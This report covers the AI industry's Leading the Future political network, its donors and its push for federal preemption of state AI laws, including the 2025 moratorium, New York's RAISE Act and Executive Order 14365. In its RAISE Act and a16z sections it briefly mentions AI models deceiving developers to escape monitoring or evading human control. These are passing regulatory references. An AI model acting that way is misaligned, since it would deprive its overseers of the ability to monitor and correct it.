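# Leading the Future and the campaign for federal preemption of state AI laws

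## The failed 2025 moratorium and the launch of Leading the Future

Leading the Future is a network of American political groups, launched in August 2025, that works to elect politicians friendly to the artificial intelligence industry. It wants Congress to pass a federal framework for AI that would override many of the AI laws states have passed. Nearly all the money in its public filings comes from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and from OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna. The network launched eight weeks after the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to reject a plan that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for years.

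### Preemption, super PACs and 501(c)(4) groups

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. The US Constitution makes federal law supreme wherever Congress has acted within its powers, which include regulating interstate commerce. Congress tends to preempt state laws when companies that sell nationwide face different rules in different places. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, a newsletter article critical of the proposed 2025 moratorium, cites the national food-labelling standards of 1990 as an example. Supporters of AI preemption similarly complain about a "patchwork" of state laws.

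In May 2025, the House of Representatives voted to preempt state AI rules even though there were no federal rules to replace them. The law firm DLA Piper's *Ten-year moratorium on AI regulation proposed in US Congress* (2025) calls this kind of preemption uncommon.

Leading the Future's network uses both a super PAC and a 501(c)(4), so only part of its funding is on the public record. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. It must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). A 501(c)(4), named after a section of the tax code, is a non-profit advocacy group that may lobby and run advertisements about issues, usually without naming its donors. Critics call such spending "dark money". Both forms have become a major channel for corporate and private wealth since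 the Supreme Court's 2010 decision in *Citizens United v. FEC*, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), a report by a watchdog group that wants the decision overturned.

### What the House passed

The idea of a moratorium, a fixed-period ban on states enforcing their AI laws, was about a year old when it reached Congress. Obsolete traces it to the policy analyst Adam Thierer, who proposed a "learning period moratorium" in a May 2024 post for the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. In mid-May 2025, Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, released budget text containing a ten-year moratorium, according to Tech Policy Press. Frank Pallone, the committee's senior Democrat, called it a "giveaway to big tech" and proposed an amendment to strike it. The committee rejected the amendment, and on 22 May the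 full House passed the budget bill by 215 votes to 214.

The ban was in subsection (c) of section 43201. An earlier part of the section gave the Department of Commerce $500 million to modernise federal computer systems with commercial AI. Subsection (c) forbade states, and the cities and counties within them, to enforce for ten years any law or regulation "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems that had entered interstate commerce. Transparency Coalition's *Guide to Congress' proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws* (2025), published by a group that opposed the measure, reproduces the full wording. The definitions covered much more than chatbots, since an "automated decision system" was any computational process, including ordinary statistical modelling, that issues a score, classification or recommendation to "materially influence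 or replace human decision making".

State legislatures could still have passed AI laws, since the moratorium barred only enforcement. It exempted any provision to the extent that violating it carried a criminal penalty. IAPP, the association of privacy professionals, listed this exemption among the late changes before the House vote. The moratorium also exempted laws whose main purpose and effect was to remove legal obstacles to AI or to streamline procedures such as permitting, zoning and procurement. Even these laws could not impose requirements on AI design, performance, data handling, documentation or civil liability unless the requirements came from federal law or from a general law that treated comparable non-AI systems the same way. Any fees had to be based on cost and applied equally to AI and comparable non-AI systems.

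The drafters joined these conditions with "and". On a literal reading, an ordinary consumer protection statute would not have qualified for the exemption, because its purpose is not to speed up AI. DLA Piper noted that the text left open whether the ban applied to such statutes at all, and whether a state could, after the ten years ended, pursue violations committed during them.

Under the moratorium, a state could have kept prosecuting people under a criminal deepfake law while its civil rules on AI in hiring, housing or insurance went unenforced. The laws at risk included two due to take effect in 2026. California's Assembly Bill 2013 requires developers to disclose information about their training data, and Colorado's Senate Bill 205 requires disclosures and safeguards against discrimination for "high-risk" AI, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *No state AI law moratorium in One Big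 Beautiful Bill Act* (2025). The advocacy group Public Citizen estimated that the moratorium would probably preempt more than 200 state laws.

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican and one of the measure's main advocates in the House, told a technology conference in February 2025 that "we can't preempt something with nothing". The House text would have blocked state AI laws without putting a federal standard in their place. In committee, Obernolte said he hoped the ban would not need to run its full ten years, presumably because Congress would have passed its own law by then.

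### Broadband money and the 99–1 vote

Most legislation needs 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster. A budget reconciliation bill needs only a simple majority, but the Byrd Rule bars provisions that have little to do with the budget. The Senate parliamentarian advises on what breaks the rule, and a bare ban on state AI laws looked likely to break it.

Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore rewrote the ban as a condition on federal money. States would have to observe a ten-year "temporary pause" to get a share of $500 million in new funds for the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) programme, which extends internet access to poorly served areas. In June the parliamentarian accepted this version, which surprised people on Capitol Hill. Days later she reopened the ruling, and the sponsors changed the text again. The new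 wording made clear that a state would put its share of the programme's existing $42.5 billion at risk only if it took some of the new $500 million.

That revision weakened the plan considerably by turning a nationwide ban into an offer that the states with the most AI regulation were well placed to refuse. Obsolete compared Montana and New York, which stood to receive similar amounts of broadband money. The money came to 22 percent of Montana's state budget but 0.3 percent of New York's. New York's legislature had that same month passed the RAISE Act, a safety bill for developers of the most powerful AI models.

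Opposition came from both parties. Inside Privacy, a blog of the law firm Covington, listed legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors among the opponents. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, objected that the pause would undermine state laws on children's online safety and on privacy. Blackburn and Cruz then agreed on a compromise that cut the pause to five years and exempted certain laws, including those on child sexual abuse material and on the use of a person's name, likeness or voice. To be exempt, a law also could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, thought that this phrase would lead to litigation and that the amendment seemed to fail to protect the laws it was meant to save.

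The deal collapsed during the long session of amendment votes that ended on 1 July. Blackburn joined Maria Cantwell, Ed Markey and Susan Collins in sponsoring an amendment to remove the moratorium, and the Senate adopted it 99–1. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted no. The Senate then passed the rest of the bill 51–50. The House accepted it on 3 July without trying to restore the ban, and President Trump signed it the next day.

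The 99 included Cruz, the moratorium's own sponsor, so the vote is weak evidence of how many senators opposed preemption itself. It does show that this version, which had no federal rules to replace the state ones, had no defenders left by the end of the night. Guthrie promised to keep working on the issue and said that "we're gonna have to have state preemption in the end".

### What the network's later backers had asked for

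Leading the Future played no part in the moratorium effort because it did not yet exist. Its first FEC report begins on 15 August 2025, more than six weeks after the Senate vote. Any link between the network and the moratorium would be through the people who later funded the network and their goals.

Early in 2025 the White House invited comments on a planned AI Action Plan, and Andreessen Horowitz replied in March. *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan* (Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault, 2025), a summary of the firm's submission, argued that the federal government should lead in regulating AI models because the market for them is national. States would continue "policing harmful conduct within their borders". The summary also argued that lawmakers should regulate harmful uses of AI rather than the development of models, because compliance rules weigh most on start-ups with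 few or no lawyers. In the submission itself, as Obsolete quotes it, the firm asked for a federal law that "preempts state-specific restrictions on model development".

Andreessen Horowitz's stated position is narrower than what the House passed. The firm said it would leave the regulation of conduct to the states, but section 43201 would have suspended conduct rules such as a civil statute on how employers use AI to screen applicants. Some claim that the firm pushed for more in private. An unnamed tech lobbyist told the newsletter Obsolete that the moratorium was a "fluke" that came from Andreessen Horowitz and not from the largest technology companies. Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety non-profit, said that the firm and other tech lobbyists were "certainly pushing" preemption. Van Beek was lobbying against the moratorium, and neither account comes with documents.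 The firm did not answer Obsolete's request for comment.

In its submission, OpenAI went further in one respect, asking for preemption together with a national framework that would be "purely voluntary" for companies. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said in June 2025 that some regulation was still necessary but that a state-by-state patchwork would be "a real mess". Google and Meta also asked the White House for preemption, and TechNet, a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, proposed a moratorium on state laws about the most advanced models until national standards existed. The future funders of Leading the Future were part of a broad industry campaign, and the evidence does not show that they in particular started it.

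OpenAI's corporate position is also separate from Greg Brockman's donations. OpenAI does not appear among the donors in the main committee's filings. Stan (2026) reports in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* that Brockman described the gifts as personal, and that the company published a statement in 2026 saying "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI". Some OpenAI employees still criticised the donation as an attempt by the company's leadership to block regulation. OpenAI and Brockman take similar positions on state laws, which is a reason to suspect a shared aim but does not make his gifts the company's.

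### The launch of 25 August 2025

The network announced itself on 25 August 2025 in a press release, which Georgia CEO reprinted as *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025). Its stated mission was to keep the United States the global leader in AI and to serve as the industry's "political and policy center of gravity". It said it would support candidates of both parties who shared its agenda, and oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China gain the upper hand, along with the politicians behind them. In the release, the network promised a federal and state policy agenda but did not mention preemption, a moratorium or any particular bill. Fortune (2025) reported that the network would align itself with the regulatory views of David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency.

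The network planned to begin operations that year in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio and to expand across the country during 2026. Its first targets were therefore in the states, although it later campaigned for a federal remedy.

Its two leaders, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, came from opposite parties. Moffatt founded and runs Targeted Victory, a digital strategy firm whose clients include much of the Republican leadership in Congress. Vlasto was press secretary to Democratic Senator Chuck Schumer and chief of staff to New York Governor Andrew Cuomo.

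The main super PAC, also called Leading the Future, collects most of the money and passes it on to Think Big, which spends on Democratic candidates, and American Mission, which spends on Republican ones. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a critical tracker of the network's finances, notes that this structure copies Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. The advocacy arm, Build American AI, is a 501(c)(4). According to the press release, groups of that type would develop policy, score legislators, organise supporters and respond quickly to critics.

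### Pledges, money raised and receipts

Press figures for how much money the network has vary widely, mostly because they mix pledges, the network's own totals for all its groups, and the receipts its main committee reported to the FEC. The FEC filings are the most reliable of the three.

Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) for August to December 2025 lists four contributions. Andreessen Horowitz's management company gave $25 million on 22 August, three days before the launch. The form attributes this sum equally to the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The AI search company Perplexity gave $100,000 on the same day. Greg and Anna Brockman gave $12.5 million each on 12 September. With bank interest, receipts for the year came to $50.3 million. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) for January to March 2026 lists one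 contribution, another $25 million from Andreessen Horowitz on 11 February.

These contributions total $75.1 million. Andreessen Horowitz supplied two-thirds and the Brockmans one-third, while Perplexity's share was negligible. Citation Needed covers activity into the autumn of 2026 and still lists the main committee's total as $75.1 million, so no other large donor seems to have joined. The investor Ron Conway, whom the press release named as a backer, gave a further $500,000 to the network in October 2025.

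The network's public claims ran well ahead of these sums:

| Date | Network's own figure | Main committee's receipts in FEC filings |
|---|---|---|
| Launch, August 2025 | More than $100 million "committed" | $25.1 million |
| End of 2025 | $125 million "raised" | $50.3 million |
| April 2026 | More than $140 million "raised" | $75.5 million (to 31 March) |

The $125 million figure appears in an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office, and the $140 million figure, which includes the affiliated groups, appears in Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) put the amount raised in 2025 at $50.8 million and the combined cash of the super PAC and its affiliates at $49.6 million, so the party committees do not account for the gap. The rest could be money that went directly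 to Build American AI, which need not disclose it, money that went to committees that file with state authorities, or promises that the network counted as money raised.

Adding up the committees' separate spending totals can count the same dollars twice, because the main committee funds other groups in the network. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) shows that the main committee had spent $24.4 million by the end of March 2026, but $0 on independent expenditures, the category that covers advertisements for or against candidates. Nearly all of the $24.4 million went to other groups in the network: $10 million each to Think Big and American Mission, $3 million to a Florida offshoot of American Mission, and $500,000 to Build American AI. Citation Needed's combined figure of $80.8 million seems to double-count $5 million that the main committee had given to Think Big.

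At least one large promised donation did not arrive. Leading the Future had said that the Brockmans would give $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026, and told *The New York Times* in February 2026 that the second half would arrive by the end of March, but it did not. Stan reports that in June Brockman wrote to OpenAI staff that the couple had "no plans to donate more at this time" and regretted that the super PAC had become such a distraction for them.

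## The arguments for and against one federal AI framework

Leading the Future's launch release did not mention preemption, but its leaders were already attacking differing state laws in interviews. SiliconANGLE (2025) quoted Moffatt and Vlasto as saying that their opponents wanted to "erect a patchwork of regulation" and that the network would be "the counterforce". The network and its main rival, Public First, disagree less than their advertising suggests. Both accept some federal rules, and they disagree mostly about how much a federal law must contain before it may displace state laws.

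### Leading the Future's case

The network's leaders argue mostly in short statements. In CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026), Vlasto said the network wants a "broad, national, consistent framework" soon because people are adopting AI quickly. Vlasto said in Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC endorses three Dems* that such a framework would create jobs, win "the race against China" and protect children. Build American AI, the advocacy arm that Nathan Leamer runs, wants a "uniform national approach", according to Gizmodo's *Marc Andreessen-Backed Super-PAC Pours Millions Into Fighting State AI Regulations*. In the launch release, which Georgia CEO reprinted, Moffatt and Vlasto described the stakes as "economic growth, national security, and global leadership".

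They did not say in any of these statements which state laws should be preempted or what duties a federal law should contain. Andreessen Horowitz, the network's largest donor, has published much more detailed arguments. The firm does not necessarily speak for the network, but both give the same reasons.

*Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership* (Perault, 2025) made the firm's case six months before the network launched. It first argues that because a company sells the same AI model in every state, separate rules in Florida and California would force it to build separate products or follow the strictest rule everywhere. Congress has used its power over interstate commerce to prevent this before, as when it created a national market in telecommunications.

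The firm's point about start-ups and legal costs also applies to engineers. A large platform can spare some engineers to alter a product, but a start-up that moves engineers to compliance takes them off its product. Perault concluded that a patchwork of state laws burdens large companies but could "cripple" small ones. If American developers fall behind as a result, users will turn to foreign products. As proof of this risk, Perault cited the competitive model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in early 2025.

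Supporters of preemption have little evidence for the size of these costs. ACT | The App Association (2025), a trade group that wants Congress to preempt state AI laws, conceded that "the full financial impact of this multi-state approach to AI regulation remains unclear". Its more persuasive point is that even a small business that only buys AI tools may lose access to new ones if developers hold them back from some states.

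The DeepSeek example is weak support for preemption. At the time, Colorado was the only state with a broad law on AI development, and that law had not taken effect, so state regulation could hardly have held American companies back. Even Fortune's *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026), a commentary that sides with the network, concedes that China's approach is not light-touch. It sees China's advantage as having the same rules everywhere, which is a reason for uniform rules but does not show that they should be weak.

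### The funder's line between development and use

a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* proposes a law in nine parts. The five regulatory parts would punish harmful uses of AI, protect children, guard against cyber and national security threats, set a transparency standard for models, and divide authority between Congress and the states. The other four cover workers and education, infrastructure, research, and the government's use of AI.

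The division of authority matches the one in the firm's White House submission. Congress would regulate how companies develop models, and states would regulate how people use them. State civil rights law would apply if an employer's AI tool discriminated against applicants, while Congress would decide which tests a developer must run before releasing a model. States would also keep their laws on consumer protection, children's safety and mental health, and their courts would still hear injury claims. States could take the lead in insurance and education.

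In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) similarly concluded that federal rules make most sense for the development of large models. Developing a large model costs a great deal up front, serving another customer costs little, and the product is much the same everywhere. Uses such as mortgage screening are closer to what states already regulate.

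Some laws regulate both the development and the use of AI. Colorado's AI Act, as enacted, was meant to prevent discrimination when AI is used in decisions about jobs, housing and health care, partly by requiring developers to document their systems and take reasonable care before anyone used them. In a 2025 article, Perault assigned regulation of the "design, construction, and performance" of models to the federal government, and a rule against biased results could count as a rule about performance. The firm's roadmap does not settle how Congress should treat such a law.

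The roadmap also proposes modest disclosure requirements for developers. They would disclose a model's builder, release date, purpose, supported languages and terms of use, and the period its training data covers. Less powerful models would be exempt. The firm suggests that a federal office could test models for catastrophic risks, such as the ability to help with biological attacks or evade human control. It does not propose that developers publish safety plans or report accidents, which California and New York both require. If Congress adopted the roadmap as written and overrode state rules on development, those duties would disappear without a federal equivalent.

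### The opponents' case

Brad Carson, who heads the non-profit Public First Action and its affiliated PACs, argues that powerful models carry dangers as well as benefits and that companies "can't just release them into the wild with no government concern". Public First has fought attempts to preempt state laws because those laws are currently the main binding rules on AI developers. But Carson told CNBC that preemption would be "a natural part of our constitutional order" if Washington produced a "comprehensive federal approach to these problems".

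Public First also takes industry money. It had raised $80 million by the end of June 2026, including $20 million from Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI. A spokesman said Public First may use Anthropic's gift only to educate the public about AI policy and not for political purposes, but a restricted gift can still free other money for elections. Carson says employees of OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and X have also given, but the organisation does not publish a list of donors, so outsiders cannot check how much of its budget comes from the industry. The contest is therefore partly between AI companies and their staff over which rules they prefer.

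Alex Bores, the New York assemblymember who co-sponsored the RAISE Act, sees state laws as a way to start national regulation. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, Bores called it a victory in "what will soon be a national fight", according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). The sponsors' release, New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), calls the act "a new floor for AI safety". A state that acts first protects its own residents and shows Congress that a rule can work.

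Ted Lieu, the California Democrat who co-chairs a House Democratic commission on AI, objects to preempting state laws before Congress sets federal rules. He said there was "definitely bipartisan disapproval of preempting with nothing". He added that many Democrats had recently backed a children's online safety bill with a federal privacy standard that states could exceed.

In April 2026 the Tech Oversight Project, a group that campaigns against the power of large technology companies, described the network as a few billionaires paying to ban state laws that protect children and workers (The Tech Oversight Project, 2026). The FEC filings support the claim that a few donors fund the network. The group's claim that preemption is the network's "sole mission" goes too far, given the network's stated support for federal child safety rules. The group also said that voters favour state AI laws by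 two to one, but did not identify a poll in its release.

### Is there a patchwork?

Adam Thierer told Congress, in testimony at the hearing "AI at a Crossroads", that more than 1,000 AI bills were pending across the country and that a few aggressive states have outsized influence on national markets. Most bills never become law, so the number pending is a poor measure of what companies have to obey. In 2024, 41 states passed 107 laws directly about AI, according to New York University figures cited by Fu and Phillips-Robins. Twenty-two states banned AI-generated child abuse material or other non-consensual sexual images, and 17 restricted AI in political advertising or required its disclosure. Sixteen set up bodies to study AI, and 15 funded research programmes. Only Colorado put extensive duties on developers. Fu and Phillips-Robins concluded in September 2025 that conflicting state rules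 on model development were "plausible, but unrealized".

Several large states have since passed similar laws on model development. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53, a safety and transparency law for developers of the most powerful models, that same month and presented it as a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Hochul said that New York's law built on California's to create "a unified benchmark". Knapp (2026), in *Congress needs an AI framework now*, said that a 2026 Illinois law built on both, and argued that the three states were more likely to set a de facto national standard than to produce 50 different regimes. Knapp works for the Alliance for Secure AI, which lobbies for state and federal safety laws. One of Knapp's examples better supports the other side, because New York's rule that advertisers disclose AI-generated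 performers was the first of its kind in the country.

Industry lobbyists helped bring about this convergence. Axios reported that they won changes to the RAISE Act by arguing that state bills should be uniform. Stan (2026) reported in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, calls the industry's turn to state lawmaking "reverse federalism". OpenAI even asked California to toughen a law that the company had once fought.

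Business groups disagree about whether convergence between state laws solves the patchwork problem. Tech:NYC (2025), which represents New York's technology industry, called the alignment with California "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy". The American Innovators Network, a start-up lobby, thanked Hochul for the changes but still complained of a growing patchwork "for small developers to navigate" (*AIN Statement on RAISE Act*). That complaint seems inconsistent with the act, whose duties apply only to developers that train models with very large amounts of computing power.

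State laws vary most on the uses of AI, which Andreessen Horowitz, the network's largest funder, says it would leave to the states. The firm wants Congress to take over regulation of model development, where there are fewer state laws and the main safety statutes are similar. The argument that states are creating a patchwork of different rules is therefore weakest in the area where the firm most wants preemption, though it could become stronger, since any legislature can amend its law. Similar state laws also don't answer Republicans who object that California and New York should not decide the country's AI policy. If those states set the national standard, residents of other states will live under rules their own representatives never voted on.

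### Floor or ceiling

A federal floor sets minimum duties and lets states add stricter ones, while a federal ceiling stops states from going further. Axios reports that Leading the Future's main goal is to elect candidates who will prevent a "fragmented, state-by-state approach". Only a ceiling would guarantee that outcome, because under a floor companies would still have to track stricter state laws.

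Responding to a framework from Senator Maria Cantwell, Londono (2026) argued in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, that a federal law would help consumers and industry only if it were "a unifying, preemptive statute". Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, told CNBC that overriding state laws would be "the foundation of anything we do". The risk of preemption is that it fixes protection at whatever level Congress can agree on. If the federal rule proves too weak, or the technology outgrows it, states cannot add protections while Congress debates a new rule.

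Congress has often chosen something in between. The 1990 food-labelling rules were tough, and states could enforce but not change them. In 1967 Congress overrode state limits on vehicle emissions but allowed California to seek permission for stricter ones, and carmakers adapted to two standards. A ceiling can also weaken protection. In 2016 Congress replaced Vermont's labelling requirement for genetically modified food with a far weaker national one.

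Lawmakers have proposed compromises for AI as well. A bipartisan House draft would have limited preemption to three years, according to the headline of Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). New York's amended RAISE Act lets the state accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent. This gives companies one reporting standard without forcing the state to accept a weaker one.

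Carson's position is compatible with a ceiling if the federal law is comprehensive enough, and Vlasto denies that the network opposes all state laws. They disagree mainly about what "comprehensive" would require. Andreessen Horowitz's list of disclosures would probably not satisfy Carson.

### Stopping the states before a federal standard exists

The failed 2025 moratorium would have suspended state AI laws first and left the federal rules for later. Richards, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, defended it as "breathing room" for Congress. On this view, the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general could still have protected people under general consumer protection and discrimination law. Lawyers at DLA Piper were less sure that the House text would have left those state statutes in force. Perault had raised the idea of a moratorium in February 2025, suggesting that it could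 prevent lasting harm to competition while officials studied the technology.

Preemption without a federal replacement is uncommon and has practical and constitutional problems. Fu and Phillips-Robins found that writing a federal rule often helps legislators decide which state powers to remove. They also point to a Supreme Court holding that Congress may not forbid states to legislate in a field unless it also creates a federal scheme that regulates private actors.

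Preemption also poses a problem of bargaining power. By their account, federal regulation is most likely when companies fear a growing number of state rules more than a single federal one. If Congress removed the state rules first, companies would have much less reason to accept a federal law. According to Knapp, more than 250 state lawmakers have demanded that Congress not take away their authority before it has established meaningful protections of its own.

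Vlasto's calls for a "framework" imply that federal rules should come with preemption, but they do not rule out stopping the states first.

### The RAISE Act, before and after

Vlasto cites the network's support for New York's RAISE Act as evidence that it does not oppose all state laws. The network had opposed an earlier version of the act, and it campaigned against Bores even after the act became law.

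The legislature passed its version in June 2025. Hochul signed that text on 19 December on the understanding that the legislature would revise it, and a 2026 amendment replaced the original provisions. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The table compares both versions with California's SB 53. All three apply to "frontier models", which take more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Model weights are the numerical parameters a model acquires in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model.

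| | RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | RAISE Act as amended, 2026 | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the fullest duties | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Same as amended RAISE Act |
| Releasing a dangerous model | Banned if it would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" | No such ban | No such ban |
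| Deadline for reporting a safety incident | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Theft of model weights that injures nobody | Reportable if it shows an increased risk of critical harm | Not reportable as theft | Not reportable as theft |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million per violation |

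The biggest change was replacing the ban on release with disclosure requirements. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the version the legislature passed, defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, involving a weapon of mass destruction or criminal conduct by a model acting on its own. The attorney general could have sued a developer that misjudged the risk of such harm. Under New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026), large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, but the state no longer sets a level of risk at which they must withhold a model.

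The amendment kept the 72-hour reporting deadline but narrowed the incidents that trigger it. The June text would have required developers to report stolen model weights if the theft showed an increased risk of disaster, while the amended act requires a report only once the theft has led to death or bodily injury. Developers must still report a model that deceives them to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test and materially increases catastrophic risk.

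New York's law remains stricter than California's in several ways. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* lists the shorter deadline, the higher penalties for repeat violations, and a new state office. Large developers must file ownership details with the office and share its costs, and the office can add reporting requirements. California's law, unlike New York's, protects whistleblowers.

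CNBC says the network opposed Bores largely because of the "more aggressive" version of the act, and supported the final law because of changes that brought it closer to California's. The texts make this plausible, since the amendment removed the ban on release, cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent and adopted California's thresholds. But CNBC's article dates from July 2026 and cites no statement of support that the network made when the law was signed.

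The network gave a different reason in its first advertisement against Bores, which The Hill (2026) quotes as saying that the RAISE Act "hands AI to state regulators and creates a chaotic patchwork of state rules". The final law also relies on state regulators and created a new office for them. If the network does support that law, it objected to how much New York demanded of developers, not to state regulation itself.

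## The November 2025 campaign, Trump's executive order and the bills that followed

In November 2025 the White House and congressional Republicans tried again to override state AI laws, this time with public support from Leading the Future. On 18 November, Trump wrote on Truth Social that the United States "MUST have one Federal Standard" instead of 50 separate state regimes. Nathan Leamer, the head of Build American AI, posted a photograph of himself at the White House that day and said he was there to discuss "the need for a national AI framework". Both posts appear in Newsio's *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing 'uniform' national policy*, a reprint of a CNBC report.

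A draft executive order leaked the next day. The AI news site Transformer posted it first, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Draft Executive Order Would Tie Non-Deployment Funding to State AI Regulation* (2025). The draft already included a task force to challenge state AI laws and a threat to withhold broadband money from states that regulated AI too heavily, two main tools of the order Trump later signed.

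On 24 November, Leading the Future announced a $10 million campaign for a national AI policy that would override state laws. It planned television, digital and social media advertisements and, according to a memo, 10,000 calls to lawmakers' offices that week. Leamer, speaking for Build American AI, claimed "broad public demand for congressional action".

The super PAC's filings do not show where the $10 million came from. The main committee had transferred only $500,000 to Build American AI by the end of March 2026, so if the network spent the full amount, nearly all of it probably came from undisclosed donors.

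The campaign was aimed at Congress. People familiar with the discussions told CNBC that Republicans planned to add preemption to a must-pass bill so that it would not need a separate vote. Alex Bores, whom Leading the Future had just named as its first target for 2026, said on CNBC that morning that he also wanted a federal standard eventually, but objected to stopping the states before Congress had solved the problem. Republican leaders tried to use the annual defence bill, but Congress, which had already rejected the moratorium in July, passed the bill in December without preemption. Trump signed the executive order on 11 December.

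### How Executive Order 14365 works

An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It cannot override a state law, because only the Constitution, treaties, Acts of Congress and valid regulations made under those Acts can do that. Trump could only tell agencies to use powers they already had, such as suing states, setting conditions on grants and interpreting existing statutes. A state AI law stays in force until a court blocks it, the state repeals it or valid federal law displaces it.

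The order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), sets the goal of a "minimally burdensome" national framework. In it, Trump argued that 50 sets of rules are hard on start-ups, that some states force ideological bias into AI models, and that some regulate beyond their borders. The only example he named was Colorado's AI Act, which he claimed might make models produce false results to avoid unequal outcomes for protected groups.

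| Who must act | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney General | Create a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws | 10 January 2026 |
| Commerce Department | Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws, including those the task force should consider | 11 March 2026 |
| National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce agency that runs the BEAD broadband programme | Bar states with listed laws from BEAD's "non-deployment" money, as far as federal law allows | 11 March 2026 |
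| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices preempts state laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs | 11 March 2026 |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Begin deciding whether to adopt a disclosure standard for AI models that preempts conflicting state laws | 90 days after Commerce publishes its list |
| All agencies | Assess whether they can deny discretionary grants to states with conflicting AI laws, unless those states agree not to enforce them during the grant | None |
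| White House advisers on AI and on science | Draft a preemption proposal for Congress | None |

Much of this depends on the Commerce Department's list. The order does not define "onerous", but the list must include laws that require models to alter truthful outputs and laws that may compel companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. The disclosure category could matter for California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which both rely heavily on disclosure.

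Non-deployment money is what remains of a state's BEAD allocation after the state has paid for new networks. About $21 billion was left nationally, far more than the $500 million Ted Cruz had tied to his version of the moratorium. But Congress would have enacted Cruz's condition itself, while Trump was attaching one to money Congress had already provided. The threat may also have been weaker than the sum suggests, because when the draft leaked, Fierce Network's *Trump Executive Order could tie BEAD non-deployment funds to AI regulations* reported that states were widely expected to lose the money anyway.

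The order bars the White House advisers from asking Congress to preempt otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, on the state's own purchase and use of AI, or on data centres and computing infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms. The advisers could add other exceptions. These exceptions do not apply to the task force or the Commerce list, so the text would allow the Justice Department to challenge a state child safety law. The White House said it would not target laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report.

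### How far the network influenced the order

Leamer's visit is the clearest evidence of contact between the network and the White House on preemption. Leamer, who heads the advocacy arm, had access in the week the draft leaked, and his post gives the subject of the discussion. The evidence does not show whom he met or whether he arrived before or after Trump's post. The network's donors had their own access, since Marc Andreessen is a close adviser to Trump.

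The order also repeats an argument that Andreessen Horowitz had made for months, that differing state rules burden start-ups most. This is weak evidence that the firm persuaded the president, because OpenAI, Google and Meta had also asked the White House for preemption.

The $10 million campaign cannot have prompted the order, because the draft leaked five days before the campaign began. Leamer visited only a day before the leak, and officials are unlikely to have written the whole draft overnight. The campaign does not seem to have changed the order much either, since Fierce Network described the signed version as similar to the draft. Donors to the Leading the Future network could still have lobbied for an order earlier and in private, but that is an inference from their access and interests.

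White House advisers needed little persuading. When the network launched in August, Fortune reported that it would align itself with the views of David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, so agreement between them could mean that the network was following the White House. The order also gives the special adviser, Sacks's position, a role in everything from the choice of "onerous" laws to the proposal for Congress. Its complaint about ideological bias was already a theme of Trump's, who had banned "woke AI" from the federal government, whereas Leading the Future's leaders had talked mostly about jobs, innovation and China.

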